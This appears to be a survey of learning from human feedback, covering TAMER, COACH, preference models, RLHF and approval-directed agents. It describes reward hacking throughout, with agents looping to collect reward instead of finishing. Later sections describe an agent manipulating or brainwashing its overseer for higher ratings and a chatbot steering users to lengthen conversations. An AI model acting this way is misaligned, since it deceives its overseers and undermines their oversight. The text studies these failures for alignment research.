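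Experiments in which people train virtual dogs provide some evidence of this kind. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to teach dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. Each person scored 24 separate moves on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). The researchers then added up each person's scores for a six-step loop that follows the path almost to the door, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20.

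*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, analyzes the same data and reports that the trainers' average score over all moves was −0.03, which was not distinguishable from 0. The loop still had a positive total score because correct steps earned clearly more than 0 and the punishments in the garden were too small to cancel them. This helps to explain why, in the grid world, half of the trainers who mostly punished still created positive circuits. A planning agent's behavior depends on how far the score of the best action lies above 0, and a trainer can set that score too high while scolding as often as praising.

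When the researchers asked, 35 of the 39 participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so few had misjudged what a dog would want. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell a learner "that was correct", and expect the learner to understand the message rather than try to collect praise.

Such a message requires foresight, since the trainer has to know which way leads to the house. But unlike level approval, the score doesn't include the value of everything that follows. An agent that adds up these messages counts the bonus for being correct many times over, not the value of reaching the house.

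The dog data fit this reading better than level approval, though not in every respect. Fifteen participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Level approval doesn't explain the punishments, because the dog can still turn around and reach the house after a wrong step, so that step would score only slightly lower than a correct one. Another 16 participants rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the door. That looks more like a rating of the dog's position, although the researchers suggest that these participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

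The test of whether praise grows as the dog nears the goal was inconclusive. In a follow-up with 37 people and a single dog that improved over several days, rewards rose by about 0.06 for each step closer to the house. Level approval with a discount factor a little above 0.9 would produce a rise of about that size. A longer version with 41 people found no reliable rise. The route was only four steps long, so neither result is much evidence about a 19-step maze.

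Removing the end of the task separates the two causes more directly. A constant bonus cannot change the best policy when the rewards never stop, but level approval still can, as the soccer robot example showed. Knox and Stone reran the grid world task with no end.

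## The same TAMER grid world without an ending

The planning robots in the grid world ran on an algorithm that Knox and Stone call VI-TAMER. It learns its model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), from key presses just as TAMER does, but it doesn't simply take the move with the highest predicted reward. A second process, value iteration, keeps working out how much predicted reward the robot can collect from each square. For every square s, it applies the rule

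V(s) ← the highest value, over the four possible moves a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ·V(s′)

where s′ is the square that the move leads to. The 40 or so sweeps over the maze between one move and the next carry the effect of a reward back to squares further and further away. The robot then takes the move with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γ·V(s′). At a discount factor of 0 the second term disappears, and VI-TAMER behaves exactly like TAMER.

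In the new study, Knox and Stone changed only what happened when the robot reached the water. The robot still went back to the start, but the planner now treated this as an ordinary move, so the value of the last step included everything the robot could earn on later trips. They describe this as tricking the agent, because the task is still a series of separate trips.

The change matters because the robot no longer gives up future reward by reaching the water. Suppose a trainer's rewards average 0.5 per step on the way to the water and 0.3 per step around some loop. At a discount factor of 0.99, walking the 19 steps to the water is worth about 8.7 if the task ends there, and circling forever is worth 30, so the robot circles. If the task doesn't end, repeated trips to the water are worth 50, so the robot goes to the water. The route to the water is now a positive circuit too, and the trainer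 only has to make it the most rewarding one.

Knox and Stone recruited 25 people for each of the five discount factors, and the usual exclusions left 20 to 23 in each group. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 steps, the highest rate in the study. At 0.9, 14 of 20 did, and at 1, which designers normally avoid in endless tasks, 12 of 23 did. Success rates were roughly equal at all the discount factors below 1. Only the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close to statistical significance (p = 0.0574).

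Generous trainers no longer did worse. At discount factors up to 0.9, the robots that succeeded more often had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment. At 0.99, there was no reliable relationship between the two.

The two grid-world studies took place at different times, so the second might have attracted better trainers. The groups with a discount factor of 0 provide a way to check this, because removing the ending cannot affect a myopic robot. Those robots did slightly worse in the second study, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2890). Better trainers are therefore an unlikely reason for the improvement at high discount factors.

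### Detours and unfamiliar squares

If planning and myopic robots do equally well, planning is worthwhile only if it has some other advantage. The main one would be that people could teach a goal by rewarding the robot only when it reaches the water, instead of guiding every move. But people may not give such rewards even when the robot could use them, so Knox and Stone tested what the successful robots had learned besides the route.

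Knox and Stone first started each robot from each of ten squares off the shortest path and gave it 100 steps to find the water. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful robots reached it from all ten squares, and robots with lower discount factors generally reached it less often. Knox and Stone note that robots with different discount factors may have spent different amounts of time on these squares during training, so some of the advantage could come from experience rather than planning.

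In the second test, the researchers put an obstacle on the learned path, two squares below the water. They set the predicted reward for moving into that square to 0, because the robot couldn't predict how the trainer would judge a blocked move. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 successful robots still reached the water within 100 steps. One of 14 did so at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. If the discount factor made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 0.99 and 0.9 would appear about 2 times in 100.

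Discounting may explain why a discount factor of 0.99 did so much better than 0.9. A robot that keeps pushing against the obstacle gets a reward of 0 forever. A detour may lead through squares with no praise or even some punishment, so it is better than pushing only if the robot gives enough weight to the rewards at the far end. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its value at 0.99, but only 12% at 0.9.

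Knox and Stone conclude that robots trained with high discount factors learned about the goal itself. They see a "tantalizing prospect" that an agent could learn a far better policy than its trainer had in mind. The results also fit a more modest explanation. Once a robot has passed through the water, it can take the praised steps from the start again. A planning robot therefore has a reason to find a way around the obstacle, even if its trainer praised only correct moves and gave no special reward for reaching the water. On either explanation, planning helped the robots cope with a change their trainers had not prepared them for, although 10 of the 19 failed.

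### Planners that favor nearby squares

VI-TAMER can update every square because the grid has only 30. Larger tasks have too many states for that, and most practical planning methods concentrate on states the agent can soon reach. To test how this affects learning from people, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-step paths from the robot's current square and updates the squares along them. They compared it with VI-TAMER in the endless grid world, at a discount factor of 0.99.

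The local planner did much worse than the full planner. Far fewer of its robots reached the water ten times (p = 0.0001), and its median robot took 250 steps to first get there, compared with 70. The local planner also made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this caused the difference, since four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one move.

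They suspect that the cause is again the trainer's generosity with praise. All values start at 0, and praise raises the values of the squares near the robot, which the planner updates most. Distant squares stay at 0 and look worse, so the robot keeps returning to squares it has already visited. To learn to go to the water, it needs rewards for the last steps there, but the trainer can't give those rewards because the robot never takes those steps.

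A constant bonus cannot change the best policy in an endless task, but that does not guarantee that the agent will find this policy. For the local planner, removing the ending made no clear difference to overall success.

One possible remedy is to start with high values for unvisited squares so the robot explores. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, an earlier report of these experiments, Knox and Stone reject this for complex tasks because the robot would try so many things against the trainer's wishes that it would seem unable to learn. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) instead showed the robot the route once and used that demonstration to set its initial rewards. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it learned the best route in three or four trips, compared with five to eight without the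 demonstration. But one of the researchers did all the training, and at least 75% of the feedback to the robots without a demonstration was punishment. An expert who knows how the planner works can evidently avoid being too generous, but this is little evidence that other trainers can.

Mountain car gave similar results. Knox and Stone kept the 19 trainers' frozen models but removed the ending, so that a car that reached the top went back to the start. Their learning program updated its values only from the car's actual moves, so it also favored nearby states. Removing the ending improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upward, and at 0.99 it shortened trips by an average of 153 steps. Even so, performance peaked at 0.7 and fell steadily at higher discount factors, with especially poor results above 0.9. A discount factor of 0.7 beat full myopia by only about 8 steps, which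 chance could explain. As in the first mountain-car test, the models came from people who had taught myopic cars.

In a final grid-world study, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water was, and randomly assigned trainers to the full or local planner, with or without an ending. The full planner succeeded far more often without an ending than with one (p < 0.0001). With an ending, it did worse than the local planner, perhaps because the local planner was less able to find positive circuits.

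A later survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), says the endless version of the task overcomes the conflict between planning and doing what the trainer wants. The experiments support this only for a task small enough that the agent can plan over every state.

### Recommendations and later practice

Knox and Stone recommend that an agent learning from human reward either be myopic or treat its task as endless. They advise myopic learning for present applications, where agents will probably have to plan locally. For research they advise planning, because they expect it to bring the greatest gains in the long run.

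Some later work followed the first part of this advice. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes TAMER in a general form that allows planning. But when 561 museum visitors trained agents to play a version of Super Mario, the researchers set the discount factor to 0.

Other researchers have added up live feedback successfully even in tasks that end. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate agents continuously by moving a mouse. They added each rating to the task's own reward and had a standard reinforcement learning program maximize the discounted sum. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same kind of program without human help.

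The rewards in two of the three tasks, finding a treasure and catching an opponent, suggest why generous ratings did no harm there. The agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 10 for success. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reports that the ratings ran from −1 to 1, so even the highest rating could only cancel the penalty for a step. No loop could earn a positive total, so the agent had nothing to gain by delaying success to collect more ratings.

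### What the successful trainers rewarded

VI-TAMER's success is evidence that an agent can safely add up foresighted approval in an endless task only if the trainers' scores were foresighted. Knox and Stone consider a simple scoring rule, +1 for a move that fits the desired route and −1 for any other, and report that the participants' descriptions of their own strategies support it. Like the praise in the dog experiments, such scores mark a move as correct and leave out the value of what follows. In an endless task, a robot that keeps to the route gets the highest possible score at every step, so no other behavior can earn more.

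Level approval would have led to a different result in the same maze. Suppose reaching the water is worth 10, the task's discount factor is 0.9, and the trainer scores each move by the whole value of what follows. On an endless series of 19-step trips, each trip's steps score from 1.7 for the first to 11.6 for the last, and average 5.3. A robot that steps back and forth beside the water alternately scores 9.4 and 10.4. With a planning discount of 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 988, while repeated trips from the same starting square are worth about 517, so the robot would stay beside the water. In the experiment, 19 of the 23 robots with a planning discount of 0.99 reached the water five times, so most of their trainers were probably not giving level approval.

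## Human feedback that scores improvement, mistaken for reward

If most of the trainers in the maze were not reporting the whole value of the future, they may have been marking each move as right or wrong, or comparing it with what the robot usually did. If they were comparing, the score for a move should change as the learner improves. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which fits this idea, but fatigue could also explain it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, James MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether the same move can earn praise from one trainer and punishment from another, depending on what the learner did before.

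### One step, three ratings

Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After every step, they moved a slider between punishment and reward, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed examples. In the examples, a bad dog cut straight through the green squares, an alright dog detoured around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

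Each participant watched three preprogrammed walks. On the first two, the dog's behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. On the third, every dog took the detour, so all three groups rated the same first step.

An advantage measured against the dog's usual behavior would differ between the groups. Suppose the shortest path is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the green squares 2. For a dog that nearly always crosses the green squares, the state value is about 2, so the detour has an advantage of about 4. For a dog that has learned the shortest path, the detour has an advantage of −4. The table compares these invented numbers with the actual ratings.

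| Dog's first two walks | Advantage of the detour in the example | Average rating of its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 4 | 9.8 |
| Detour | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest path | −4 | −10.8 |

The praise for the improving dog differed significantly from the ratings in both other groups (p < 0.01). This is hard to explain if people score only the action. But an advantage doesn't fully explain the ratings either. A dog that keeps taking the detour is doing what it usually does, so its advantage is 0, yet participants punished it no less than the dog that had got worse. They seem to have compared the dog's behavior with the best path as well as with its past behavior.

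Praising a mediocre action and later punishing the same action when it is repeated can be a sensible way to teach. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to do this.

### How COACH uses the feedback

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses a trainer's feedback in place of the program's own estimate of the advantage. In a standard *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates, after each step, how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH has no critic, because the trainer does that job. After feedback f on action a in state s, the program changes the policy's parameters θ by

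Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the step size, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

The version for live training also keeps a fading record of recent actions, an *eligibility trace*, and applies each new piece of feedback to all of them. An action can get credit for praise that arrives much later, so in effect the program adds up feedback over time. This is harmless when the feedback is an advantage, even if the agent's policy is still poor. Suppose the dog takes the shortest path half the time and the detour half the time. The state is worth 8, so the two advantages are 2 and −2, which average 0. Advantages average 0 under the current policy in every state, so whatever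 the agent does now, its expected later feedback adds up to 0. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* uses this to prove that a variant, E-COACH, converges under advantage feedback. With level approval, later feedback averages V(s) instead and does not cancel.

In a simulated grid like the dog's, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that plans over reward. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. When the simulated trainer gave +1 for every correct move, Q-learning did badly because it avoided ending the task. It could keep collecting reward through a positive circuit, stepping back for 0 and then forward again for +1.

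COACH did best when the feedback was the advantage under the learner's current policy. Q-learning still performed poorly after 100 episodes in 14% of runs, and 29% of TAMER runs never improved. TAMER's failures show that myopia is not enough if the meaning of the scores changes during training, because an agent that remembers old praise for a detour is comparing scores from different stages of its learning.

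The robot test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. A trainer used a game controller to teach it five behaviors involving a ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or moving back and forth between the two objects. COACH learned each behavior in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

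TAMER also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a larger reward for staying still, so the smaller one lowered its prediction. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. The trainer in all these tests was one of the researchers and deliberately scored improvement, so the tests show that COACH can use such feedback but provide little evidence of how often other people give it.

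### Two models of a comparison

When people compare two segments of behavior instead of scoring single actions, the program looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. For this to work, the designer has to assume something about how people choose.

The usual assumption is that people add up the reward within each segment, its *partial return*. The probability of preferring the first segment is then

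P = logistic(sum of rewards in segment 1 − sum of rewards in segment 2)

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare segments by their *regret* instead. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the amount by which it falls short of the best available action. This is the negative of the optimal advantage, and a segment's regret is the sum over its steps. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its goal. One segment shows two steps toward the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each half the time. But each step away from the goal has a regret of 2, because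 it uses one step and requires another to undo it. The second segment therefore has a regret of 4 and the first has 0, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time.

To test the models, the researchers taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors are roughly equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so people followed neither model closely. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the vehicle's position improved more. This analysis combines the values of the starting and final positions into a single number, so by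 itself it does not show that people subtract the first from the second.

### An advantage under the name of reward

In their later paper on advantage mistaken for reward, Knox and colleagues ask what a program learns if it assumes partial return but people choose by regret. They write both models in one form:

P = logistic(sum of g over segment 1 − sum of g over segment 2)

The function g is the reward if people choose by partial return and the optimal advantage if they choose by regret. The program fits g to the choices the same way in both cases, so when people choose by regret, it learns an estimate of the advantage. The designer, expecting a reward function, then has an agent plan over that estimate.

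Treating exact optimal advantages as reward would do no harm, as the earlier proof showed. But an estimated advantage can be slightly above 0 for the best action in some state. Suppose the delivery robot is at the customer's door. Delivering the parcel gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Every other action gives a reward of -0.1, and rewards are not discounted. The robot can also step back onto the path, wait there, or return to the door. The program has learned every advantage correctly except one, which is too high by 0.3.

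| Action | True advantage | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver, at the door | 0 | 0 |
| Step back, at the door | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Return to the door, from the path | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wait on the path | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Stepping back and returning should lose 0.2 in total, but the learned scores for this loop add up to 0.1. Without discounting, a planning robot can collect an unlimited total by walking back and forth. At a planning discount of 0.99, the loop is worth about 4.9 and delivering is worth 0, so the robot never delivers. The error doesn't change the choices of a myopic robot, which still delivers at the door because 0 is more than −0.2, and returns from the path because 0.3 is more than −0.1.

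An error in the other direction can stop the myopic robot but not the planning one. If the score for returning were too low by 0.3, a myopic robot on the path would compare −0.3 for returning with −0.1 for waiting, and wait forever. A robot planning with a discount factor of 0.99 would calculate a discounted total of −10 for waiting forever, so it would return to the door and deliver. Myopic agents are vulnerable to errors that change how the actions in a state rank, while planning agents are vulnerable to errors that build up around a loop.

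Knox and colleagues tested estimated advantages in small grid tasks, using artificial preferences that followed the regret model exactly. They first shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0, and planning and myopic agents then performed identically in 90 grids. They advise against this shift in practice because it could change the best policy if people had judged by partial return.

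Without the shift, the results depended on how the program treated end states. Comparisons alone don't determine the constant in the scores, but designers can determine it by letting segments continue past the end of the task, with extra steps that earn 0. In 30 random grids, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Planning agents did poorly without these extra steps, while myopic agents did about as well either way.

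The researchers also used the loop with the highest total learned score to predict which agent would do better in a given task. A planning agent will never finish if that total is positive and will always finish if it is negative, so planning should do worse when the task requires the opposite. They ran 1,080 trials with different grids, amounts of data, segment lengths and noise levels. Planning and myopic agents performed differently in only 75 trials, and 73 of those fit the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

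So mistaking an advantage for reward often does no harm, which may be why methods that assume partial return have worked well. The mistake even helped in another test, where Q-learning learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward because each action's score already included its consequences. But the researchers could not identify in advance what makes a loop's total positive, and they warn designers that the error often gives an agent an arbitrary bias toward or against finishing. The grids in the loop experiment had at most ten squares, so the share of trials that showed no difference may not hold for larger tasks.

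### A conversation as separate decisions

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2. In the methods they discuss, a person compares two responses to the same prompt, and a program learns to score responses from many such comparisons. Training then teaches the language model to produce high-scoring responses, treating each one as a complete task. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though a conversation may continue for many turns.

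The program is the same whether the scores are rewards or advantages, but the explanation for its success differs. If they are rewards, picking the response with the highest score needs a justification, because a good response now might lead to a worse conversation later. The comparisons cannot provide that justification, because with a single response in each segment, the partial-return model learns the same scores whatever the discount factor is. If the scores are advantages, no further justification is needed, because picking the response with the highest score is already the best policy for the whole conversation.

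The standard method trains a model with only one human-based score per response. Although the model produces the response one token at a time, which can look like planning over many steps, the reward is 0 until the last token, so there is nothing to double count.

That would change if designers added up the same scores over a whole conversation. People compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices show which response is better but not how scores for different prompts should compare. The best response to each prompt therefore need not score 0. A model that planned over these scores could gain by steering the user toward prompts that happen to have high scores, or by making the conversation longer. Knox and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants a reward function for several turns should instead use the regret model to infer the reward behind the advantages, though this is difficult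 at the scale of a language model.

### What people's preferences contain

Recent studies suggest that designers can partly choose what people's preferences measure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained groups of ten people to compare segments either by partial return or by regret. Each group's choices moved significantly toward the model it had learned. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the partial-return training had a significant effect, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring.

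Even so, the regret model fit the choices of people with no such training better than the partial-return model fit the choices of people trained in partial return. When nobody tells people how to choose, they seem to follow something closer to regret than to partial return.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant change, possibly because people were already judging that way. With nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

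*SP3O* (2026) argues that the regret model assumes people know too much, because they would have to know how the best policy would continue. The paper instead assumes that people consider how the policy they are watching would continue, which is closer to what the dog trainers did. Human feedback is also noisy. Ji and Chen found that people in the GUIDE experiments gave very different scores to nearly identical behavior at different moments. An error of a few tenths on the scale from −1 to 1 would not be surprising.

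*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes instead that people judge a segment by adding the value of the state where it ends to the reward within it, without subtracting the value of the state where it began. This would make preferences more like level approval. If two segments start in the same state, subtracting that state's value from both would not change which scores higher, so comparing them cannot show whether people subtract it.

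The difference matters once a program turns the choices into a reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider a program that assigns a reward to each state and assumes people choose by partial return. They prove that if people instead choose by improvement, between single steps from the same state, then with enough data the learned reward for each state is its value plus a constant. An agent that plans over this reward adds up level approval.

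The example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it earns 0 points and can leave only with a small probability at each step, say 1 in 100. It then enters a preparation state, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay for any number of steps. The goal state follows, which gives 20 points and sends the agent back to waiting. An agent that always moves on when it can earns 19 points every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step.

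Relative to the waiting state, the preparation state has a value of about 18.6 and the goal 19.8. If the agent treats these values as rewards and maximizes their long-run average, staying in preparation earns 18.6 per step, while a full round averages 0.38. The agent therefore stays in preparation and loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result. A much smaller error has the same effect. If the learned reward were correct except for giving the preparation state 1 instead of −1, staying would earn 1 per step, while a full round would average about 0.21.

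Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed proportion of value into the reward causes this failure if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states people want and can easily linger in the states that lead to them.

A myopic agent with the same learned values would behave perfectly. It would leave the waiting state when it could, because 18.6 is more than 0, and go on to the goal, because 19.8 is more than 18.6. With the true rewards, it would never leave the waiting state, because the preparation state has a reward of −1.

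## Approval-directed agents and the dispute over myopic training

A myopic agent does well in that three-state example because the values it compares already contain the foresight it needs. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building powerful AI systems on the same principle. His essay, reproduced on the online reference site Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

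Christiano offered approval-directed agents as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for the outcomes they expect. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its users. Christiano expected mistakes about approval to be milder. In his example, if Hugh, the human overseer, felt apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the agent Arthur would do careless work, and Hugh would probably soon notice.

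The foresight comes from Hugh. Christiano wants Hugh to rate actions higher when Hugh expects them to have better consequences. Arthur uses this foresighted approval myopically.

### The lesser of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh, so the quality of his decisions depends on whichever of them is less able. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

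Hugh might then wonder why he shouldn't just play the game himself. Christiano answers that the ratings are hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, perhaps with assistants and powerful computers, but the real Hugh doesn't have to do that thinking. Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions than he would normally make. For example, he might rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its moves. If he could think hard about each of billions of such choices, the system could play far better than he does. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or could himself oversee a more capable successor.

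In *Abstract approval-direction*, a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that judging actions requires an overseer to know much less than judging the whole future does. The overseer has to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, and people could work out which one holds a diamond if they reflected for long enough. If the AI hasn't worked it out, the overseer doesn't have to either. This is still a high standard when the AI knows a lot.

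### The bridge

If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, only their order would matter. He usually can't, so the sizes of the gaps between ratings matter too. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He thinks Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will drive across, because driving is 99% likely to be the best action.

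Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can judge the decision by what Arthur knew, rating crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome would be, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for unnecessary caution. The table illustrates the second remedy with invented ratings.

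| Rating method and action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1: drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1: detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rated by outcome: drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rated by outcome: detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Ratings by outcome lead Arthur to take the detour. They are also close to level approval, the kind that causes the most trouble when an agent adds it up.

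### Arthur and tomorrow's ratings

In one version of the proposal, Arthur learns from examples what Hugh approves of, and at each step he takes the action with the highest predicted approval for that step. Hugh can rate any past action whenever he likes. A sufficiently clever Arthur will realize that he is predicting whatever rating Hugh later enters, but Christiano expects that he "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". Arthur's choice today doesn't take into account the ratings of tomorrow's actions, so he gains nothing today by making Hugh easier to please tomorrow. Christiano contrasts him with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximize its total reward.

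This protection can fail if Hugh rates today's action tomorrow, because the action may have changed his mind by then and Arthur's prediction will take that into account. Christiano notes that the prediction depends on what Hugh does later, which depends on what Arthur does now. Christiano would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

Hugh can close the gap by judging each action before it happens. Steven Byrnes (2026) explains this in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* with a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of a human evaluation has a reason to brainwash the human. If the human instead evaluates the agent's plans beforehand, a plan to brainwash them scores badly, because they haven't been brainwashed yet.

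Byrnes sees something similar in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend would love that friend's praise, but usually won't get it by trickery, even if the trick would certainly work. The friend would be pleased later, but the person considering the trick imagines the friend being appalled by it now. Byrnes offers this as evidence that such motivation is possible in an intelligent mind, but says he doesn't know how to build it into an AI. No real person could inspect the millions of plans an AI considers, so the AI would need a learned substitute for Hugh, which could be wrong.

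### If Arthur adds the ratings up

Now suppose Arthur maximizes the sum of Hugh's future ratings. He handles Hugh's letters every day, and Hugh rates a day of honest work at 0.8. Arthur could instead spend one day persuading Hugh that everything he does is excellent. Hugh as he is now would rate that day at 0.2, but once persuaded, he would rate every later day at 1.

A myopic Arthur compares 0.8 with 0.2 and answers the letters. With a planning discount of 0.9, honest work forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, while a day of persuasion followed by perfect ratings is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Arthur therefore spends the first day persuading Hugh, as he would at any planning discount above 0.75.

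This problem is separate from double counting, and the remedies for double counting don't solve it. Making the task endless doesn't help, because it already is. Difference approval doesn't help either. If Hugh subtracts 0.8 from every rating, honest work earns 0 and the day of persuasion earns −0.6, but each later day earns 0.2, for a total of 1.2. The proof that planning over exact advantages is harmless requires that no score exceed 0, and Arthur's persuasion leads Hugh to give scores above 0.

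Planning also removes Hugh's veto. A myopic Arthur never takes an action that Hugh rates below an available alternative, but a planning Arthur will accept a low rating now if it leads to enough high ratings later. A planning Arthur also fails less gracefully. If an apathetic Hugh gives generous ratings, for example, Arthur has a reason to keep him apathetic.

The rating scale also causes trouble. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and the others a 0, as Christiano suggests for simple settings, a planning Arthur may find a positive circuit. If Hugh reports action values instead, Arthur double counts future value. Each rating still reflects as much foresight as before, but Arthur's behavior no longer follows Hugh's ranking of the actions.

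### Ngo's objection

In 2020 Richard Ngo questioned whether training an agent myopically on approval is any safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. He argued that if designers knew the ideal reward function, the best feedback for a myopic learner would be the optimal action value under that reward. To predict this value, the learner has to work out where each action leads, just as an agent trained on the reward itself would. If thinking about the distant future is what makes an agent dangerous, both kinds of training encourage such thinking.

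Ngo also gave a formula for turning any approval function M into a reward function R with the same optimal policy:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here max M(s′, a′) is the highest approval available in the next state, or 0 if the task has ended. The formula is the equation for the optimal action value, solved for the reward. An agent that plans over R with discount factor γ calculates action values equal to M, so it ranks actions by M.

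To test this, suppose the delivery robot can also stand at the garden gate, one step from the door, and the overseer gives accurate level approval with γ = 0.9.

| Action | Approval (M) | Equivalent reward (R) | Difference approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish, at the door | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait, at the door | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Walk to the door, from the gate | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the gate | 8.1 | 0 | −0.9 |

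The approval for waiting at the door is 9, and the best approval on the next step is 10, so the equivalent reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The formula recovers the task's original reward, which is 10 for the delivery and 0 for everything else. A robot that plans over R walks to the door and finishes the delivery, while one that plans over M waits at the door forever, as before.

So using approval myopically is equivalent to planning with a different set of numbers. This equivalence does not justify planning over the approval itself, and Ngo did not suggest doing so. The formula works because it subtracts the part of each approval that later rewards will supply.

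The discount factor used to convert the approval also has to match the one the robot plans with. If a designer converts the approval with γ = 0.5 and the robot plans with 0.99, waiting at the door earns 9 − 5 = 4 per step, or 400 in total, and the robot never finishes.

A correct conversion requires the approval for the best action in the next state, which Ngo acknowledged is hard to find when there are too many actions to check. The conversion also preserves the overseer's mistakes. If Hugh wrongly prefers waiting to finishing, a robot that plans over the converted reward will wait as well.

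Another researcher, Alex Turner, objected that the equivalence proves little about danger. Suppose an overseer gave every action in every situation a random score. The formula would produce a reward function for those scores too, but no one would expect an agent that followed them to seek power. Turner concluded that an argument about the risks of approval has to consider how people decide what to approve.

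### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, later one of the researchers behind MONA, agreed that a planning agent trained on the converted reward would be no more dangerous than a myopic agent trained on the approval. But he saw little reason to convert the approval. It already solves the problem of *credit assignment*, working out how much each action contributed to later results. The conversion discards that solution, so the agent has to find it again.

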